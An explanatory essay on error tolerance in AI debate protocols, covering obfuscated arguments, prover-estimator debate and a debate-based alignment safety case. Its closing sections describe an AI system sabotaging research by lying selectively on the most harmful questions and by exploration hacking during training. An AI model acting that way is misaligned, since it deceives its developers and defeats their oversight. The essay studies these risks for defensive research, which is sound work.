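When nobody can mask the questions, the computation that uses the answers may still tolerate a few errors. Irving's protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* aims for this when the errors come from the human who answers questions at the end points. It assumes the human is wrong on at most a share τ of questions under a distribution μ, and nobody knows which ones. Here τ is the share of wrong answers a protocol can tolerate, as distinct from the honest debater's own error rate ε.

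The challenger chooses a set of questions with a total probability of at most τ. Whenever the human answers one of these questions, the challenger may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that survives every such replacement. The human's real mistakes form one of the sets the challenger could have chosen, so they can't overturn the argument either.

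The set is far too large to write down. Irving therefore takes a snapshot of the challenger at the start, called Cliff, and asks it whether a given question belongs to the set. The protocol resets Cliff to the same state before each query so its decisions stay consistent. It also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't put too many in the set, which requires no human answers. About 20,000 questions would distinguish a Cliff that puts 0.1% of questions in the set from one that puts in 0.2%, with a 3% chance of error either way.

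Cliff has to decide which questions will matter at the bottom of the tree before anyone has written it, which could be very hard. Building the set during the debate might be easier, but questions in different branches can overlap, so Irving doesn't see how to divide the allowance between them. He is also unsure what the protocol achieves when both debaters have limited computing power.

Irving's question of which distribution to use also matters here, because the protocol can sample from μ only if someone knows what μ is. Developers can measure the distribution that debates produce, but adding the overwriting rule would change how the debaters play, and therefore change that distribution.

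### How to choose the tolerance

Wei Dai, who raised the halting example described earlier, also asked how anyone would decide on τ. Irving wants assumptions about humans that experiments can verify. But for many of the questions we would want humans to answer, we have no correct answers to compare theirs with.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. In some cases, a team of experts with more time can answer more accurately, and comparing their answers with the ordinary ones gives some idea of the error rate. This requires knowing μ, which is hard. Otherwise, developers could set τ by what is competitive instead of what is safe, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". They would raise τ until the protocol began to hold back progress on the task they cared about, then lower it a little.

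The competitive approach finds the largest error tolerance that developers' resources allow, but doesn't show whether the real error rate is below it. If the error rate is higher, the guarantee fails without any warning from the protocol. The first approach transfers quite well to a debater, since developers can compare its quick answers with those it gives after much longer work. The comparison would miss any misconception that persists through the extra work, so it gives a lower estimate of ε, not an upper bound.

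Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple. Tired or rushed people make mostly random mistakes, but manipulated people make directed, predictable ones. A similar problem arises for a debater if its accuracy depends on what the opponent has already written. The error set E would then change during the debate, and an ε measured on isolated questions would not cover the mistakes the opponent induced.

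### What carries over to a debater's mistakes

If a computation gives the right result whenever wrong answers have a total probability of at most τ, it does so whether those answers come from a human or a debater. An honest debater with ε below τ, measured under the same μ, would therefore still compute the right answer to the main question.

But the honest debater might still lose, because its opponent can make it defend a wrong answer, as in the example of the 99 papers. When a human answers wrongly, the other inputs to the computation can outweigh the error. To protect the debater as well as the claim, the rules would have to let the debater give up a limited share of its answers and show that the claim holds without them. The withdrawals discussed earlier allow this for one path at a time.

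### Spot checks on a fixed list

Chen and colleagues, whose single-prover proofs need no challenger, define tolerance differently. They count errors among the questions asked during one computation, and require the result to hold for every input, whatever wrong answers are given to a share τ of those questions. When later questions depend on earlier answers, one wrong answer can change the questions that follow, but correct answers to the changed questions don't count as errors.

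A low average error rate does not guarantee that a computation stays within this allowance. If no question is more than K times as likely as under μ, the expected share of wrong answers is at most Kε. By Markov's inequality, the chance that more than a share τ are wrong is at most

Kε / τ

With ε = 0.001, τ = 0.01 and K = 1, this is 10%. With K = 10 it is 100%, so clustered mistakes could still defeat the computation every time.

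The simplest of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question it put to the oracle, with the answers. It sends the verifier a hash of the list, a short code that makes it infeasible to change the list later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list matching the hash, and that the computation accepts the claim when it uses those answers.
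3. The verifier picks 2/τ entries at random, asks the oracle the same questions and rejects if any answer differs.

If the claim is false, more than a fraction τ of the list must be wrong, so the random entries miss every wrong entry with probability at most (1 − τ)^(2/τ), or about 13%. Repeating the check lowers this probability further. The cryptographic proof protects only against provers with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power. In these protocols, the number of questions to the oracle grows with the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers.

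Nobody can steer this protocol towards a known mistake, because the prover fixes its list first and the verifier then draws at random. But the strict rule in step 3 is hard on an honest prover that errs. In the formal model, an honest prover copies its answers from the oracle, so the issue never arises. An AI prover would have to predict what people would say. Suppose 0.1% of its predictions are wrong and τ is 1%. The claim is true and the computation accepts it, but the verifier checks 200 entries and finds at least one mistake with probability

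1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

A more lenient verifier could check 1,000 entries and reject only if at least five are wrong. It would reject the honest prover 0.4% of the time. A liar must have more than 1% of the list wrong, so the verifier would accept a liar at most 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not analyse this variant, but the change affects only the counting in step 3.

This kind of tolerance is closely related to fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues show that this sensitivity is at most of the order of 1/τ for such a computation. However, the protocol requires an explicit description of the entire computation at the start, whereas a debater can invent its decomposition as it goes. Chen and colleagues say that tasks nobody can describe in advance remain an open problem. They have not yet tested their protocols experimentally, and they don't know which realistic oversight tasks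 are robust enough.

### When one check covers every answer

Chen and colleagues also apply polynomial structure to the oracle. Suppose the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial O over a very large finite field. The prover commits to two polynomials, G, which encodes the list of questions, and F, which encodes the answers. It proves that the computation accepts with these answers. The verifier then picks a random point u in the field and asks the oracle a single question, to check that

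F(u) = O(G(u))

If the prover has changed even one answer, F and O(G) are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at no more than D points. With a degree of a billion and a field of 2^128 elements, the check misses the lie with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The computation no longer needs to tolerate errors.

An honest prover fails the same check almost every time if even one answer in its list is wrong, whether or not the mistake affects the result. The check is this strict because O is a low-degree polynomial, which also lets the prover correct its mistakes. It can mask each question and recover the answer from random points, with an error rate below 3ε per attempt. If ε is 0.001 and the prover takes the majority answer from eleven attempts, the chance that any of a billion answers is wrong is at most about 0.03%.

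An AI debater probably couldn't use this protocol. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but most points in the larger field correspond to no entry in the database. The verifier needs the oracle's value at one of these points, and the prover has to be accurate on most of them. For a database, a computer can calculate the values. A person asked for a judgement at such a point would have no question to answer, and there is no reason to think that human judgement follows a low-degree polynomial. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

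### Steps without a safety margin

Even a robust argument usually depends on a few steps where a single error defeats the whole argument. In a list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a debater that first spells out what a question means and then presents several pieces of evidence. If it misreads the question, all the evidence supports the wrong claim. Even if the later steps can tolerate errors, the debater will fail at least as often as it misreads the question, and an opponent who chooses the opening question can pick one the debater is likely to misread.

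AISI expects accidental mistakes at such steps to do less damage than intentional ones, and asks for a proof that a debate needs less stability if it only has to prevent intentional mistakes. The worked examples here support that expectation only when the opponent can't choose the step. If the opponent can choose it, an honest debater's fixed mistake does as much damage as an intentional one.

AISI also asks whether arguments in ordinary language have an equivalent of the threshold theorems for unreliable computers. Those theorems show that if each component fails rarely enough, a machine can make even a long computation reliable by copying every step and correcting errors as it goes. They generally assume that failures are independent or nearly so. If three copies of the same model misread a question in the same way, a majority vote among them would not correct the error.

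## Estimates whose errors the opponent cannot locate

The defences so far correct the honest debater's mistakes, allow for them or keep the opponent away from them. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an estimator replaces the challenger and gives probabilities instead of picking a branch. The protocol leaves the estimator's errors in place, but they do no harm as long as the prover can't predict them. It responds to the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an honest challenger loses because it can't find the flaw in a false argument.

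### The obfuscated arguments problem

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the flaws because they are few and the argument is long. Barnes and Christiano describe how to produce one. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, but has only about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for this subclaim, treats it as established and repeats the process. After ten repetitions in defence of a wrong answer, its argument relies on about five false subclaims. It doesn't know which ones are false, and neither does an opponent with the same abilities.

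An honest challenger who can't locate the error can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest challenger can also say about a long and correct argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a variant of the earlier prime-number example. The dishonest debater claims that the huge number RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, and the honest debater can't say which claim is false. The honest debater relies on a primality test and uses a lemma to prove that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the lemma and the step that relies on it. A judge who checks steps at random will find no errors in the honest argument and almost none in the dishonest one.

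Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than checking the honest proof. Judges had no such clue in their physics debates. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

Honest arguments also tend to be long. An expert may reach an answer quickly using concepts and intuitions from experience. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace these shortcuts with many small steps, and may not know which steps to check for an error.

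### Betting on the estimator's errors

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the honest side to locate the flaw. A debate of depth d goes as follows:

1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover bets that the estimate is too low or too high, or declines to bet by calling it about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
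3. The estimator gives a probability to each of the 2^q possible combinations of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination from this distribution and applies the aggregator. The result settles the bet.
4. The prover picks a subclaim. The estimator's distribution already implies a probability that this subclaim is true, and the next round starts from that estimate.
5. After d rounds, the prover bets once more, and the judge's decision on the remaining subclaim settles the bet.

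Let p be the estimate, and let a be 1 if the result is "true" and 0 if it is "false". Each bet pays the prover

s × (a − p)

times the stake for that round, where s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The stake grows by a factor of ρ from one round to the next and reaches 1 when the judge decides. The prover also receives a starting reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if an answer drawn from the estimator's first estimate matches its own. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, the starting reward is 1/1,024, and the stakes are 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

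Training relies on the prover receiving more reward, on average, when it answers the main question correctly. The judge does not declare a winner of the whole debate.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims joined by AND. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. In the earlier protocols, an honest challenger would have to pick one subclaim to challenge and would usually pick a true one. The estimator instead reports that the main claim is false, that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one.

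Every combination in this distribution makes AND return "false", as the estimator predicted, so the prover can't profit from the first bet. The estimate for each subclaim is now 90%. If the prover picks one at random and bets that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. At a stake of 1, this averages

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that the estimate is too high also gains nothing on average. If the prover splits the chosen subclaim into ten and hides any lie in the same way, the estimator gives each new subclaim a 1% chance of being false, and the prover again gains nothing on average.

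The estimator's distribution has to describe how the answers depend on one another. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, each with a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true 35% of the time. This would contradict the estimator's first estimate of zero, and the prover would win by betting that the estimate was too low.

The estimator is badly wrong about the false subclaim, which it considers 90% likely to be true. The prover could gain from this error only if it had a better idea than the estimator of which subclaim was false. If it could pick a subclaim with a 30% chance of being false, betting that the estimator's 90% was "too high" would earn it 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on average. The prover can therefore exploit an honest estimator's errors if they follow a pattern it can predict, but not if they are random.

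### Estimates that pass every test the prover can apply

To prove that such an estimator exists in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use outcome indistinguishability, a concept that Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. A test f receives a question x, the estimator's distribution h(x) and a list of answers z, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The answers are either the true ones or a random draw from h(x). The estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test in a given family,

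| E[f(x, z, h(x)) with true z] − E[f(x, z, h(x)) with z drawn from h(x)] | < δ

where both averages run over the questions that come up. The family contains every test that the prover could carry out with a few calls to its own strategy.

For example, suppose the estimator gives claims about date libraries a 95% chance of being true, but only 80% of them are. The test returns 1 if the question is about a date library and the answer is "true", and 0 otherwise. If a tenth of the questions are about date libraries, the test averages 0.08 on the correct answers and 0.095 on answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities, so it detects a difference of 0.015.

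If the prover writes only claims about date libraries, the difference rises to 0.15. The proof allows for this because it averages over the questions that this particular prover produces in each round, and it needs no limit on the density ratio K within the debate. However, the estimator has to suit the prover, so a prover with different habits may need a different estimator.

Each of the prover's rewards is a test in the family, since it depends only on the question, the estimates, the answers and the prover's own moves. Indistinguishability therefore limits the prover's average gain to less than 2δ per round, whatever subclaims it writes. Apart from this gain, the prover receives only the starting reward, which it gets about as often as its main answer is correct.

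Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by online gradient descent, a method that improves a set of numbers through repeated small corrections:

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that detects a difference of at least δ between the estimates and the truth. If there is none, stop.
3. Shift probability towards the answers that the test associates with the truth, adjust the numbers so that they are valid probabilities again, and return to step 2.

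A standard bound on gradient descent limits the average difference over T corrections to 3√(2^q / T). Since each correction responds to a difference of at least δ, we get

T ≤ 9 × 2^q / δ²

With three subclaims and δ = 0.1, this is at most 7,200 corrections. The finished estimator only has to store the list and apply it to each new question, calling the prover's strategy as it does so.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure, because step 2 compares the estimates with true answers that would take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a fairly small estimator exists, but a developer would have to hope that ordinary training on the rewards finds one that works as well.

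The estimator's size grows as q × 2^(3q), because it must handle every combination of answers. Doubling the width q from 5 to 10 makes it about 65,000 times larger. For the earlier claim about 99 papers, 2^(3q) is more than 10^89, so the proof's estimator is too large to use for that split, even though the split's ρ is below 4. The required δ is also very small. To keep the prover's gains below 1% of the starting reward over four rounds, a three-way majority vote with ρ = 1.5 needs a δ of about 0.00015. At that δ, the bound allows up to 3.4 billion corrections.

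### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest prover also has to earn more than a dishonest one, which requires its argument to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most some small number b, the aggregator's output changes with probability at most ρb. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity from the section on random draws. In code review, a stable argument might consist of overlapping tests, so that the conclusion holds even if one of them is unsound.

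Suppose an honest prover defends a true claim through four rounds of ten subclaims joined by AND, but the rules set ρ to 4. A dishonest estimator reports that the claim is certainly false, so the prover misses the starting reward of 1/1,024. The estimator then reports that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with its first estimate, yet each subclaim's probability is off by only 0.1. If it does this in every round, the estimate that reaches the judge is off by 0.0001, so the prover can earn at most 0.0001, about 90% less than the starting reward.

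Setting ρ to 10, its true value for this split, would remove the incentive. The starting reward would then be 0.00001, and the estimator would lose ten times as much by lying as it saved. But an honest prover would receive so little reward that the training signal would be very weak. If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

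The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones. This led to an error in its main theorem, which Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected in the version of July 2026. The dishonest estimator just described shows why the definition matters. It makes each subclaim, taken on its own, only 0.1 less likely to be true than it should be. But if the first nine are true, it makes the tenth certainly false, a conditional error of 1. The prover examines one subclaim at a time, so it can bet only against the error of 0.1.

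### Independent and correlated evidence

The first version also included a theorem, omitted from the current version, about when stable arguments exist. It adapted John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The prover replaces each piece of evidence, at every level of the argument, with a majority vote over several independent pieces. If each piece is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. Using five at each of four levels takes 5⁴ = 625 pieces of evidence for every original one.

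The calculation fails if the pieces of evidence share a weakness. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed note by a newcomer to the field, considers evidence that all depends on the same assumption. If that assumption fails 1% of the time, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces it counts. A judge who checks one piece at a time sees the expected error rate of 1% and has no reason to suspect a problem.

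Weaker correlations also limit what extra evidence can do. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, n pieces of evidence whose errors have correlation c are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent pieces. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand pieces are worth about 91, and no amount of evidence is worth more than 100. The note also gives a worst-case bound on how often the majority fails. For evidence with an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the majority can fail up to 0.41% of the time, even with unlimited evidence.

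The corrected definition of stability already allows for such correlations, and under it voting can't protect against them. A single piece of evidence has a ρ of 1, while a unanimous vote of 99 has a ρ of 1.98. A split whose outcome depends on its subclaims always has a ρ of at least 1, because all the relevant answers could be wrong together.

An honest prover may supply correlated evidence unintentionally. If it has a misconception about a drug, it may misread every study involving that drug in the same way. Taking evidence from several language models would probably only partly solve this, because different models share some errors, as described earlier.

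### What the honest prover must get right

The estimator can be wrong about a great many subclaims without losing anything, but the theorem requires an honest prover to answer every query in the decomposition correctly for most opening questions.

A dishonest estimator that knows about one of the honest prover's mistakes can get the prover to bet on it. Suppose the prover is picking which subclaim goes to the judge, and it believes a false subclaim is true. The estimator gives that subclaim a 99% chance of being true and agrees with the prover exactly on all the others. The strategy in the completeness proof is to pick the subclaim where the estimate is furthest from the prover's own answer, so the prover picks the false one and bets that 99% is too low. It expects to gain 0.01, but the judge finds the subclaim false and the prover loses 0.99.

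The prover picks the branch in this protocol, but a dishonest estimator can still steer that choice by choosing where to leave a gap. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, an honest prover earns 1/1,024 per debate, so one such loss cancels its earnings from about a thousand debates. If the prover declined to bet on small gaps, some lies would go unpunished. In a stable tree, a lie about the main claim may leave an error of only 1/256 by the time the debate reaches the judge, and a prover that ignored gaps of 0.01 or less would not bet against it.

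This imbalance explains why the theorem about the trained system demands so much. Let κ be a small allowance that sets how accurate the final answers must be. The theorem requires the honest prover to be free of mistakes throughout the tree on all but a fraction κ/ρ^(d+1) of opening questions. If the tree has N subclaims and mistakes are independent, the prover's error rate must be no more than about

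ε = κ / (N ρ^(d+1))

The table uses κ = 0.01 and four rounds, and assumes that every subclaim in the tree is true.

| Aggregator | Subclaims in the tree | ρ | Honest prover's reward | Error rate the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 120 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 1 in 91,000 |
| At least 8 of 10 | 11,110 | 3.3 | 0.0024 | 1 in 460 million |
| AND of 10 | 11,110 | 10 | 0.00001 | 1 in 110 billion |

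A prover with an error rate of 0.001 would make at least one mistake in 11.3% of the trees built from three-way votes, whereas the theorem allows 0.13%. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the prover would do better than they imply if the estimator failed to find the prover's mistakes. Clustered mistakes would also help, because fewer trees would contain a mistake.

The recommended training schedule makes a dishonest estimator more likely to find an honest prover's rare mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always trains against a strong response to its current behaviour. The extra updates give an honest estimator time to adapt to a dishonest prover's habits, but they also let a dishonest estimator learn where an honest prover goes wrong, much as the attackers did by training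 against a frozen KataGo.

### Correct on most questions, on average

The guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the prover commits first. If the decomposition meets the conditions above and is stable on the same share of questions, then at every approximate equilibrium the prover answers more than

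1 − 5κ

of the opening questions correctly. With κ = 0.01, this is more than 95%. Of the 5κ, the proof allows 2κ for questions on which the honest prover or its argument may fail, κ for gains that slip past the estimator and 2κ for training that stops slightly short of the equilibrium. The first version of the paper, with its flawed definition, gave 1 − 4κ.

Because the prover moves first, the proof provides a good estimator for each prover but no single estimator that works against all of them. Li and colleagues' later protocol, which uses random draws, has one honest strategy for each side that works against every opponent and on every question. They consider this kind of equilibrium much easier to reach in training.

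The estimator also needs access to the prover's knowledge. In the formal model, it can call the prover's strategy at every step, which is realistic if both are copies of the same model. If the prover is much stronger, it could understand its own arguments when the estimator does not.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can judge whether training has succeeded from the prover's average reward. If the prover can't find stable arguments whose subclaims it can answer, the reward falls below a known threshold. A low reward could mean that the prover's mistakes were damaging its performance, but it could equally mean that the prover was lying or that its arguments were unstable.

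### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. The original problem was to distinguish honest arguments that are long and fragile from obfuscated ones, since a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Prover-estimator debate rejects both, so in her view it does not solve the original examples. She also found it a bit misleading that the paper's title refers to avoiding obfuscation. The 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

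The team behind the protocol replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had probably not realised that these arguments threaten only completeness, and that the result should be significant for those people. They asked whether Barnes doubted that the existence of a small estimator would matter in practice. They agreed with her that experiments were needed, and said that follow-on studies of debate and similar methods had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem her own experiments had revealed. Barnes favoured experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and wanted the standard to be very high reliability instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

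Barnes's objection is stronger for a prover that makes mistakes. The protocol shows that an honest second debater doesn't have to locate a flaw that its opponent can't locate either, which is progress on soundness. But an honest prover now has to find a stable argument and answer everything in it correctly. If its only stable argument depends on a subject where it is unreliable, it has to choose between an argument the protocol rejects and one the estimator can exploit.

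### When a mostly honest system is enough

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers what a developer could do with a guarantee of this kind. It describes a system that does AI research inside a company and is mostly honest, meaning that its share of wrong answers stays below a known limit. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research by producing false results.

The sketch divides the work between two copies of the system. One discusses research ideas with the developers but can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, and it runs for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, doing one or two weeks of human work. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre, which limits how far the system could combine several wrong answers into a larger plan.

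To make precise its assumption that a few errors cause only a little damage, the sketch borrows a formula from Christiano. Let D be the most damage that a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

D × k × √T

up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, if D is 1 and k is 100, the average loss per decision is at most 1 after 10,000 decisions and at most 0.1 after a million. The bound is useless if D is catastrophic, because the damage could occur before retraining had any effect.

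The limit on errors does not control which answers are wrong. With κ = 0.01, an honest system might make mistakes at random on up to 5% of questions, while a dishonest one could answer 95% correctly and lie on the 5% where lies would do the most harm. The developer therefore has to show that the deployment could tolerate the errors whichever 5% of questions the system gets wrong.

The limit also depends on who chooses the questions. By the earlier bound on the density ratio, someone who could make any question up to 20 times as likely could raise the error rate from 5% to 100%. The sketch's rule that only the company's own developers ask questions would not suit a public service, where anyone could search for questions the system gets wrong and ask them repeatedly.

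The sketch also relies on continued training, which works only if the system tries to earn as much reward as it can. A system might avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. One check proposed in the sketch is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward does not fall significantly, this is some evidence that the estimator was already playing well and that the prover had not been holding back. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the extra training could also have taught the estimator where an honest prover makes its mistakes.
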